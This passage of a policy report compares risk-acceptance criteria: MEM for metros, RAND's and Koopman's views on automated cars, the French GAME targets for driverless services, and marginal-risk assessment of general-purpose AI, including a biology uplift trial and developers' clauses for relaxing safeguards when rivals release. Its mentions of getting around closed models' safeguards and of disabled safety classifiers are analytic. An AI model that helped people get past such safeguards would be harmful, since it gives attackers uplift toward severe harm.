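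Two in 10,000 fits neither definition very well. It is roughly the rate at which German children of these ages died around 1990 from all causes, including cancer and car crashes. Deaths from technology alone would have given a clearly lower figure. About 8 in 100,000 of these children now die each year. If one in six of these deaths were accidental, a limit set at 5 per cent of the accidental deaths would be about one in 1.5 million, far stricter than the limit in the standard.

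A defender of MEM can drop the word "endogenous" and keep the argument. The total death rate of the safest age group is a reasonable measure of how little risk a person can face in a modern society, and adding a twentieth to it is a modest increase whatever the causes. But road deaths raise this baseline, so a country that protects its children badly from traffic would also allow its metros to be more dangerous.

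### Why twenty systems

Twenty looks like a convenient round number. Haugen and Rausand say only that the maximum increase "has been set" at one in 100,000, and the usual explanation is based on twenty systems but doesn't list them. A child in a German city might use a bus, a tram, a lift, an escalator, a bicycle, a gas boiler and a dozen electrical appliances in one morning, and live near a railway line and a chemical plant. Fifty would be an equally defensible count. To stay within the same total, each of fifty systems could add only one death per 250,000 people a year. If each kept the present limit, together they could add 5 deaths per 10,000 people a year, two and a half times the baseline.

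The boundary between systems is also unclear. A metro might count as one system, or its trains, signals and platform doors might count as three, each with its own allowance. A supplier of platform doors would prefer the second answer. Bianco and colleagues describe SBB's first step as comparing the individual risk from a particular hazard with the limit. If engineers did this for each hazard separately and never added up the risks, ten hazards could together expose a passenger to ten times the limit.

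At least part of this objection has good replies. The total risk to a child depends on how dangerous the systems actually are, and most are probably well below the limit. SBB's engineers report that the individual risk to passengers is usually in the acceptable range. Many new systems also replace old ones, so the number of systems a person is exposed to grows more slowly than the number approved. Changing twenty to thirty would make the limit only 1.5 times stricter. That is less than the width of one of the frequency classes that Braband and colleagues use because risk estimates are so imprecise. Fifty would matter more, but the limit would still stay within the same order of magnitude.

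Other methods lead to similar numbers. Haugen and Rausand's slides include one set of example criteria for workers in which a yearly risk of one in 100,000 is negligible and one in 1,000 is the maximum. This makes one in 100,000 a plausible limit for passengers, who have less control over the danger than workers do. The comparison supports the number but gives little support to deriving it from children's death rates, which an engineer who relied on the comparison would no longer need.

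### What happens as fewer children die

Germany, where MEM originated, now has a rate of about 8 in 100,000, less than half the baseline in the standard. United Nations estimates for recent years imply a worldwide rate of about 60 deaths per 100,000 children aged 5 to 14. Taking 5 per cent of each rate gives limits of about 0.4 and 3 deaths per 100,000.

| Baseline | Deaths per 100,000 children a year | Limit per million exposed people a year | Limit per 100 million hours, at 500 hours a year |
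|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 1999 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Germany, recent years | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| World, recent years | 60 | 30 | 6 |

A metro built exactly to the 1999 limit would carry two and a half times the risk that the limit would allow in Germany today, although nothing about the metro has changed. The limit falls with the natural death rate, so better cancer treatment would have made the rule for trains stricter. There is some reason for this, because as other causes of death recede, a given risk from technology makes up a larger share of the danger a child still faces, and richer societies tend to demand more safety. But healthier children do not make the limit cheaper to meet, and MEM provides no way to decide when a further reduction in risk is no longer worth the money.

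The worldwide figure is harder to defend. At 30 deaths per million passengers a year, the older of the two hypothetical metro lines would pass easily. A country could accept more dangerous trains than Germany simply because many of its children die of malaria, and people who already face the highest risk of death would get the least protection from technological risks. That contradicts the argument from equality, which was one of the best reasons for adopting MEM.

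The obvious remedy is to use one figure everywhere, based on the countries where children are safest, and to stop updating it. Railways have in effect stopped updating theirs. In 2016, Bianco and colleagues still gave the passenger limit as one in 100,000, although the German death rate at these ages had already fallen well below the baseline. A fixed figure gives designers certainty and ensures that more disease in a country doesn't loosen its railway safety standards. But it also turns MEM into an absolute criterion justified by an earlier generation's mortality statistics.

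### Where engineers use it

MEM seems to have had less influence on German practice than its origin would suggest. Haugen and Rausand say that Germany applies it to transport systems, but German railway law, as the previous section described, requires at least the same safety as the recognised rules would give and does not mention the death rate of children. Braband (2009) describes a provisional German standard for assessing safety defects in products, and its acceptance criterion is also "at least the same safety".

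Swiss railways provide a clearer example. The federal transport office, BAV, has a handbook on judging the individual risk to passengers and staff when a railway must prove that a planned measure creates no unacceptable risk. According to Bianco and colleagues, the office recommends a MEM-type approach for projects that cannot comply with all the regulations. The railway then has to show that no passenger or employee faces an unacceptable individual risk.

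SBB's signalling department developed its own two-step version. The engineers first estimate the risk to an individual commuter and compare it with the limit of one in 100,000 a year. If the risk is higher, SBB must reduce it at any cost. If it is lower, they do an ALARP-style cost-benefit analysis. The second step makes up for a weakness of MEM, which on its own would give a railway just below the limit no reason to install even a very cheap improvement.

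SBB protects train drivers less than passengers, however. Its limit for drivers is one death per 10,000 drivers a year, ten times the passenger limit. The engineers base it on typical accident risks at work, and argue that a driver can do more than a passenger to prevent an accident. Even so, they find that the risk to railway workers exceeds its limit more often than the risk to passengers does. If SBB held drivers to the passenger limit, it would probably have to pay for many more protective measures, so the higher limit for drivers may matter more in practice than the limit for passengers.

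MEM has attracted less interest for automated cars, where Cieslik and colleagues found that attention was moving to a positive risk balance. One reason may be the number of existing road deaths, which TU Delft puts at about 650 a year among 17 million people in the Netherlands. That is roughly 4 per 100,000, four times what MEM allows a single system. If automated vehicles replaced all Dutch traffic and halved that number, they would save 325 lives a year but still cause about twice as many deaths as MEM allows. MEM doesn't count the deaths a new system prevents by replacing a more dangerous one, so a regulator who insisted on the limit could end up keeping a system as dangerous as road traffic in use when a safer one was available.

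## The case for the human driver as the baseline for automated vehicles

A regulator can avoid that outcome by comparing automated vehicles with the human drivers they would replace. If a machine drives more safely than people do, every kilometre it takes over from them lowers the expected number of deaths, so keeping it off the road until it is even safer leads to more deaths.

*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, argued that it was sensible to allow autonomous vehicles once they were safer than the average human driver, because perfection might be impossible or too expensive for any developer to pursue. At the time, crashes were killing about 30,000 people a year in the United States and injuring more than 2 million. RAND also warned that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rule required instead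 of as safe as they could.

### What RAND's model calculated

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how delaying the introduction of automated cars would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that allows the cars onto the market when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the documentation for their model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), they argue that one also has to ask how safe the cars will become, because their effect on road deaths may be much greater in the long term than at first.

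RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures its researchers modelled. In the first, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and by 2060 they account for 80 per cent of all miles travelled. In the second, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars go on sale only in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, and they reach the same share of traffic in 30 years instead of 40. By 2070 the cars have saved 1.1 million lives in the first future and 580,000 in the second, so about 520,000 more people die when regulators wait.

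The slightly safer cars of the early years contribute little to this difference. Crashes killed about 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. If automated cars had driven 5 per cent of the miles that year with a 10 per cent lower death rate, they would have saved about 185 lives. With 80 per cent of the miles and a 90 per cent lower death rate, they would have saved more than 26,000. Early introduction saves more lives in the model mainly because it gives the cars more time to spread and improve.

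The argument therefore depends on whether automated cars have to be in wide use to improve. RAND reasons that their software learns largely from experience on varied roads and in varied weather, and that small test fleets collect that experience slowly. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation, or from a few cars with safety drivers, waiting would cause far fewer additional deaths. *The Enemy of Good* considers rapid improvement without wide deployment. The two policies might then lead to similar numbers of deaths, but Kalra and Groves find these conditions implausible.

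Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the futures, and over shorter periods the permissive policy was better in nearly all of them. The researchers put the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

This agreement means less than it seems to, because under the permissive policy the cars are by definition 10 per cent safer than the average driver when they go on sale. The model therefore does not cover the case in which a regulator wrongly believes they are safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car had reached a given level of safety. The 2020 launch also did not happen, so the totals are best read as an illustration of how the effects of delay can compound, not as a forecast.

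RAND disclosed that Kalra was also married to the co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced the report, which went through peer review.

Kalra thought the right threshold for regulators to allow automated cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend allowing them as soon as they beat the average, because she feared that a crash caused by even a relatively safe car could provoke a backlash and halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else.

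### What a lower death toll leaves out

In 2017, the German ethics commission on automated driving adopted the positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less total harm than human driving. Some engineers define it a little less strictly. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the American safety engineer Koopman requires only that an automated vehicle's risk be no greater than a human-driven vehicle's.

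Koopman considers a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that all American cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has just run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year, and thinks people would be right to reject it.

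The example is deliberately extreme, and someone who wants to minimise deaths could answer that the 30,000 survivors matter as much as the children. But the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Koopman does not want to hold the technology back until it is perfect, and he says that once a vehicle meets the positive risk balance, the prospect of further improvement on that measure is no reason for delay. He would add conditions that a lower death toll could not offset. An automated vehicle should not, for instance, move risk onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians, or break traffic rules without good cause. A school-zone defect would keep the cars off the road until the manufacturer had fixed it.

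He also objects to measuring safety only per mile. If automated travel is cheap, people will probably travel more. Cars that are 10 per cent safer per mile would cause 8 per cent more deaths if total mileage rose by 20 per cent. Kalra and Groves allowed for this by making the change in travel a variable in their model, but a simple rule of "safer per mile than a human" does not account for it.

### Which human driver?

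A death rate per kilometre averages over everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers each cause one unit of risk a year, and the other five, who drink or speed, cause 19 units each. The average is 1.9 units, so a machine that is 10 per cent safer than average causes 1.71. If all 100 drivers switch to it, total risk falls from 190 units to 171. But if only the 95 careful drivers switch, perhaps because they are the ones who buy new cars, the total rises to about 257. A calculation based only on the average would show a gain in both cases.

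A lower baseline is possible too, since the law lets beginners drive. Koopman imagines a city in which every car is automated and drives as well as the average licensed 18-year-old. Its roads might be much more dangerous than today's, because only a small proportion of drivers now are that young, they mature within a few years, and other people often compensate for their mistakes. Yet there might be no specific defect for a regulator to order the manufacturer to fix.

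European rules use the competent and careful driver as the baseline, which is stricter than using the average driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines two sets of rules for approving vehicle types. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in some conditions but still need a driver who can take over. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver in the conditions the manufacturer designed them for. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

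This has the same structure as GAME, with a person's driving in place of the reference system. An automated vehicle passes if it is at least as safe as the careful driver. Because the definition refers to overall risk, it also seems to allow better protection of passengers to offset more danger to pedestrians, which is the kind of exchange Koopman would forbid. Nolte and colleagues criticise the drafting because neither regulation defines "risk" or "safety", so engineers have to infer from context what they must prove.

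British rules use the same baseline. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a set of safety principles and compares automated vehicles with a careful and competent human driver.

Nobody has statistics on the careful, competent driver. Police record crashes, but not how many kilometres people drive carefully without having one. Engineers can instead take a particular situation, such as a car cutting in sharply, and ask whether a competent driver could have avoided the collision. UN Regulation No. 157 uses the concept of reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and acknowledges that an automated system will prevent only some of the collisions that a competent driver could not. Engineers can also start from the average accident rate and reduce it by some factor to represent a better driver.

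Annex II of the EU regulation, quoted in STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. They must consider accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, as far as this information is available. Two manufacturers could therefore arrive at quite different figures for the same careful driver.

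A professional driver would be a still stricter baseline. STRMTG, the French technical service that also wrote the guide for metros and tramways, argues that a transport service should meet this standard because bus drivers are professionals. Koopman would use two human baselines together, comparing an automated vehicle's overall harm with that of similar human-driven vehicles, and its ability to avoid crashes with that of a competent commercial driver.

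### How GAME applies to driverless road services

France applies GAME itself to automated road transport. Article R. 3152-2 of its transport code closely follows the 2017 decree on metros and tramways, except that engineers must also consider the traffic conditions they can reasonably foresee on the route.

The rule covers services, not privately bought cars. A system consists of the vehicles, the equipment for remote intervention, a predefined route or area, and the rules for operating and maintaining them. It could be a shuttle between a station and a business park, or a robotaxi service in one district. The November 2025 versions of the guides also cover driverless goods transport.

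STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) uses the same three methods as for metros, again putting standards ahead of comparison and explicit risk analysis. Vehicle type approval is required but does not prove that the service is safe, because it covers only the vehicle. Every project must also analyse its own route because, as with tramways, the analysis of one junction cannot be used for another.

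STRMTG does not accept a bus as the reference system for a driverless shuttle, although the bus it replaces would be the obvious choice. Under the same-type rule, the reference must be another automated road system, again with two years of good service. A project may refer to another kind of transport for a component that both share, if the independent assessor agrees. Excluding buses makes sense because most of a bus's safety depends on its driver, and the driver is the main difference between a bus and a driverless shuttle.

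A project that no standard fully covers has to use explicit risk analysis if there is no suitable automated system to compare it with. For each hazard, engineers first look for a recognised standard from another field. A tram rule can limit how sharply a vehicle brakes when passengers are standing, and bus regulations specify handrails and floor surfaces. For a fire on board a driverless shuttle, an unstaffed metro is in some ways a better model than a bus, because neither the shuttle nor the metro has staff on board to deal with it.

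This method is available only if a single outside standard covers the whole hazard. The standards must also be compatible with one another. STRMTG gives the example of a limit on deceleration that protects standing passengers from falls but prevents the vehicle from braking hard enough to avoid a collision. Where no single standard is sufficient, the engineers have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The French procedure allows them to set a numerical target from human accident data for some types of accident, mainly collisions, but only where the data are reliable, sufficient and representative of the planned service.

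STRMTG also excludes RAND's main argument from the proof, because its ban on counting travellers drawn off the roads applies to automated shuttles as well as tramways. An operator can use human accident rates to set the safety target for its shuttles, but it cannot justify missing that target by citing the car journeys they would replace.

### The accident figures behind the French target

An annex to the technical guide lists accident rates for setting this target. The rates come from police reports on accidents that injured or killed someone between 2015 and 2019. Three of them each cover all types of vehicle on one class of road, and a fourth covers urban public transport networks. An accident counts as fatal if at least one person dies within 30 days.

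STRMTG multiplies each rate by 0.2. The factor represents the competent and careful driver together with the EU's goal of reducing road accidents in the medium term. Applied to the recorded figures, it gives these targets:

| Human-driven comparison | Recorded fatal accidents per billion km | Target per billion km | Distance per fatal accident at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 0.38 | 2.6 billion km |
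| National roads | 7.92 | 1.58 | 630 million km |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 1.26 | 790 million km |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.68 | 176 million km |

"At least equivalent" thus means five times safer than the record of human drivers. On ordinary streets and country roads, human drivers have one fatal accident per 158 million kilometres, and an automated service is allowed one per 790 million. A fleet of ten shuttles that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year would take about 1,600 years to drive 790 million kilometres.

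STRMTG does not divide the factor between its two purposes. EU policy for the decade to 2030 aims to halve road deaths. If that goal accounts for a factor of 0.5, the careful driver accounts for the remaining factor of 0.4, which means being two and a half times safer than the average driver. That is plausible, given how many fatal crashes involve alcohol or speeding, but a factor of 0.3 or 0.6 would be plausible too. The EU's goal is also for future roads, so including it makes the target stricter than any comparison with present driving would justify.

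The same factor applies to urban public transport, so an automated shuttle has to be five times safer than the trained drivers it replaces. If the factor were meant only to adjust an average driver's record to that of a careful professional, it would be smaller for public transport, where professionals already drive.

A small shuttle on town streets fits either of the last two rows, since it resembles both urban public transport and ordinary traffic on "other roads". The public transport comparison allows it 4.5 times as many fatal accidents per kilometre. STRMTG associates the three road categories with individual travel, so a robotaxi would presumably have to meet the stricter target even if it used the same streets as the shuttle.

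Public transport's higher rate of fatal accidents does not necessarily reflect worse driving. Its vehicles are heavy and run on crowded streets among pedestrians. The method of counting may also exaggerate the difference, since a crash between two cars counts once against the combined kilometres of both, while a crash between a bus and a car counts fully against the bus network. If a bus carries ten people on average and a car 1.5, the recorded rates become 2.8 fatal accidents per billion passenger-kilometres for public transport and 4.2 for other traffic, which would make public transport safer by that measure.

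An operator may combine the rows to match its route. A robotaxi service that drives 30 per cent of its distance on motorways and the rest on other roads would have a target of about one fatal accident per billion kilometres. The operator may also propose different accident data if it can show that they are recognised, statistically representative and better suited to the service. The independent assessor has to check the choice. This check matters because an operator can make its target several times easier to meet by choosing a favourable comparison.

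The correction has a different effect for accidents that injure without killing, because many are never reported to the police. STRMTG therefore multiplies the recorded rate by 3.4 on national and other roads and by 2.9 on motorways before applying the factor of 0.2. On other roads, the recorded 107 accidents per billion kilometres become an estimated 364, and the target is 73, only about a third below the recorded rate. For urban public transport, where STRMTG does not correct for missing reports, the target is 115. The choice of comparison therefore changes the target for injuries by a factor of only 1.6.

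The targets count accidents rather than deaths, so a crash that kills one pedestrian counts the same as one that kills twenty passengers. The figures therefore do not reflect the concern about collective accidents that is prominent in the guide for metros. STRMTG does recommend a margin for public sensitivity to accidents in automated and collective transport, but does not specify its size.

Someone who accepts RAND's reasoning would find the whole target too strict. Suppose a service on other roads has about 3.2 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, half the human rate. It would save lives wherever it replaced an average driver, yet it would miss the French target by a factor of 2.5. If people drove 100 billion kilometres in place of such vehicles, there would be about 315 more fatal accidents. Refusing a few shuttles would do negligible harm, and a strict target may prevent the kind of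 backlash that Kalra feared. The target would be harder to defend if automated services could replace a large part of French traffic.

### From the target to the vehicle's software

The engineers still have to translate a rate for the whole service into requirements for its parts. They first subtract the share of accidents that they cannot usefully treat as a matter of probability. These include mechanical failures, mistakes by operating or maintenance staff, and collisions that even a careful driver could not reasonably avoid, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Experts estimate this share at first, and the operator then monitors it in service. If it were 20 per cent, the target on other roads would fall from 1.26 fatal accidents per billion kilometres to about 1.

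They then divide this target among the dangerous situations that the vehicle's electronics and software could cause. For each situation, they multiply its frequency by the probability that it leads to an accident, and the sum of these products must not exceed the target. Suppose they allot a tenth of the target to running red lights, and one time in twenty another vehicle is positioned to hit the shuttle and cannot avoid it. The shuttle may then run a red light at most about twice per billion kilometres.

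This step makes the target stricter than it looks, because the recorded rates cover only fatal accidents, while the engineers have to count every scenario in which someone could die. On other roads the police record 17 injury accidents for every fatal one, and many of the injury accidents could probably have killed someone. A service calculated to meet the target might therefore have far fewer fatal accidents than the target allows.

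The procedure is weakest where engineers divide the allowance for each function between component failures, such as a broken camera, and errors of perception and judgement, such as software misinterpreting the image from a working camera. Engineers can estimate how often many electronic components fail, but for errors of perception and judgement, STRMTG describes "probability" as only a convenient way of speaking. The allowance for these errors determines how much analysis and testing the developer must do, and nobody measures their rate directly. Yet these errors most closely resemble the mistakes of a human driver, who is the starting point for the whole procedure.

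Many hazards have no useful human accident rate. In one of STRMTG's examples, a car is burning at the roadside. The automated vehicle detects the car but not the fire, and the car explodes as the vehicle steers around it. A human driver would see the flames, but engineers can't work out from that how often the automated vehicle may make this mistake. They instead rate the situation by how severe the accident could be, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and whether the people involved could avoid it. With the example's ratings, the risk is unacceptable under the guide's illustrative risk matrix, so the operator would have to reduce it.

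The operator also has to deal with particularly dangerous places, even when the target is based on averages. STRMTG suggests changing the layout of a junction that the vehicles cannot handle safely, or suspending the service in bad weather. This partly answers Koopman's objection, because a good average would not justify repeated accidents at one school crossing.

The procedure may stop using human drivers as the baseline as automated services become established. Once a service has run for two years with a good record, a later project can use it as the reference system instead of the accident rates of human drivers. But such a record adds little evidence about fatal accidents. Ten shuttles would cover about a million kilometres in two years, and even if they were a hundred times more dangerous than the target for other roads allows, they would have an 88 per cent chance of killing no one.

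## The case for judging general-purpose AI by the risk it adds

A driverless shuttle does one job that people did before it, but a general-purpose AI model has so many uses that nobody can name a single system it replaces. Developers and researchers therefore often estimate the harm to expect if the developer releases the model and subtract the harm to expect if it does not. The difference is the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models.

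Suppose criminals defraud 10,000 people a year with e-mails they write themselves. A new model comes out, and the next year there are 10,300 frauds, 4,000 of which involve the model. If nothing else has changed, 3,700 of those 4,000 would have happened anyway, so the model's marginal risk is 300 frauds a year.

Judging a model by its marginal risk is closer to MEM than to GAME. When a new metro line replaces an old one, the old line's accidents stop, but a new model leaves search engines, textbooks and earlier models in place, so any harm it adds comes on top of theirs. But MEM also limits the risk a system may add, whereas with marginal risk someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

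### Why not blame the model for the whole danger?

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is strongest where the model gives people information they can already find with a search engine. If any encyclopedia explains how a dangerous virus spreads, a chatbot that withholds the explanation inconveniences students and protects nobody. A regulator that held the chatbot responsible for the whole danger of biological weapons would have to treat encyclopedias and university libraries the same way. It would also misdirect its effort, because it could not distinguish a model that changes what criminals can do from one that repeats what they already know.

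But a model may add a great deal of risk even if every fact in its answers is already online, because it can select the relevant facts, explain them and correct the user's mistakes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, makes roughly this distinction between gathering information and helping people use it. For biological and chemical weapons, it puts a model that gathers public information in the lowest of three risk tiers, and one that gives a non-specialist something like direct access to an expert in the second. Judging the added risk therefore requires comparing what people can do with and without the model, which is much harder than checking whether a text is on the internet.

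### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The procedure assesses one kind of misuse at a time. They tried it on the automated search for security flaws in software, and on sexual images altered to show a real person without consent.

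The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Those who search for security flaws range from lone hackers to states, while those who make the images are mostly individuals who target public figures or people they know.

The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had tools that search for flaws automatically, and people faked sexual images with Photoshop well before generative AI. One bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.

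Third, the analyst lists existing defences. Software companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and they layer their protections so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to break in. Defences against the images are weaker. Social media platforms can take them down, but people can make them with software that runs on ordinary computers.

The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only in the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. For the images, they found plenty of evidence. Users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, others with no expertise could then use the adapted model, and there were already documented victims.

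The fifth step is to assess how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws, and they have better access to that software than attackers do. Image models are small enough to run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Platforms can still act against the images and the models built to make them.

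In the sixth step, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding security flaws but considerable for sexual images. The finding on sexual images is good evidence against critics' occasional suspicion that marginal risk is just a way to excuse every release.

The first result has held up poorly. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically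 as models improved. Because they stated this assumption, a later reader knows what to recheck, whereas a policymaker who remembered only "low marginal risk" would not.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only that the studies had not shown that open models increase the risk. This is a fair comment on research, but using it as a rule for approving models would reverse the burden of proof. Under GAME, the builder has to show that a new system is at least as safe, so a lack of evidence either way counts against the builder.

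The procedure also has no method for weighing a model's added risks against its benefits, and it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave out scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people.

### The baselines developers use

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, an earlier policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues compared open models with either closed models or older technologies. These two baselines can give very different results. An open model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with a closed model, especially if users can easily get around the closed model's safeguards.

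The largest developers have each published a framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The clearest baseline is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but that was before ChatGPT, so the comparison is roughly with the internet before chatbots. The company's 2026 governance framework uses the same baseline in its second tier.

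OpenAI also uses a past baseline to decide which dangers to track. One condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools. OpenAI again gives the tools of 2021 as an example. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is instead how productive OpenAI's own researchers were in 2024.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of these conditions. In the February 2025 version of that framework, a model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If another tool would do just as well, the model does not reach that level. Google DeepMind's thresholds also refer to what a model adds. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the company's framework, which added a threshold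 for models that could manipulate people well enough that one should expect additional harm on a severe scale.

Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each report assesses both overall and marginal risk. The two can differ widely. For example, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that poses a real risk in absolute terms but adds little risk because a competitor's model is as bad or worse.

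None of these thresholds specifies how much added risk is too much. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful", and two careful analysts could disagree about whether a 40 per cent increase in a novice's chance of success is meaningful.

### An experiment with the internet as the baseline

That 40 per cent comes from a real experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked, including the AI summaries on search pages. This comparison closely resembles the one in OpenAI's framework.

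The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The participants were given no protocol, so they had to work out a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

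Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people worse at the work, and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on any single task either.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models had more success in growing cells, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the steps of the tasks, even where they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more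 than a doubling of that chance.

The trial was too small to narrow this down because the researchers had expected much higher success rates, of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true effect were to raise completion of the core sequence from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent (about 1.42 times), by a standard calculation a trial would need around 1,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Nobody is likely to run a trial that size for each new model.

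Even a precise result would have measured only part of the marginal risk. All the participants had agreed to try, so the trial could not show whether access to a model leads more people to attempt something they would otherwise have thought too difficult. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were also off, so the result reflects the models' abilities rather than those of the protected products most people use.

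The result is weak evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two of the eight weeks. These models often got DNA sequences wrong, which particularly hindered participants in the assembly task, and newer systems may make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that novices needed to see the techniques, and an assistant that could watch them work and correct their technique might help far more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. The result is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in a real laboratory, but it was already out of date as a baseline for 2026 when they published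 it.

### When a rival releases first

If only the added risk matters, the safeguards a developer needs depend on what its competitors have released. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and a rival releases an equally capable model that answers them. The first company's refusals still frustrate legitimate biologists, but an attacker can use the other model.

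OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

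The last condition limits a race to the bottom. If the rival's safeguards stop 60 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent, OpenAI could not go below 60 per cent. But the least careful developer would then set the minimum for everyone else, and could lower it by weakening its own safeguards further. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has complied.

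A second unprotected model may still add risk. Two models make different mistakes, so an attacker can use one to check the other. If a government forces the first model offline, the second may still be available. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which most attackers cannot use.

Anthropic had a similar clause in the 2024 version of its policy. It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and argue for regulation to the US government. The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, so Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible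 Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned more generally that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it was still applying the existing framework to Astra.

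### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

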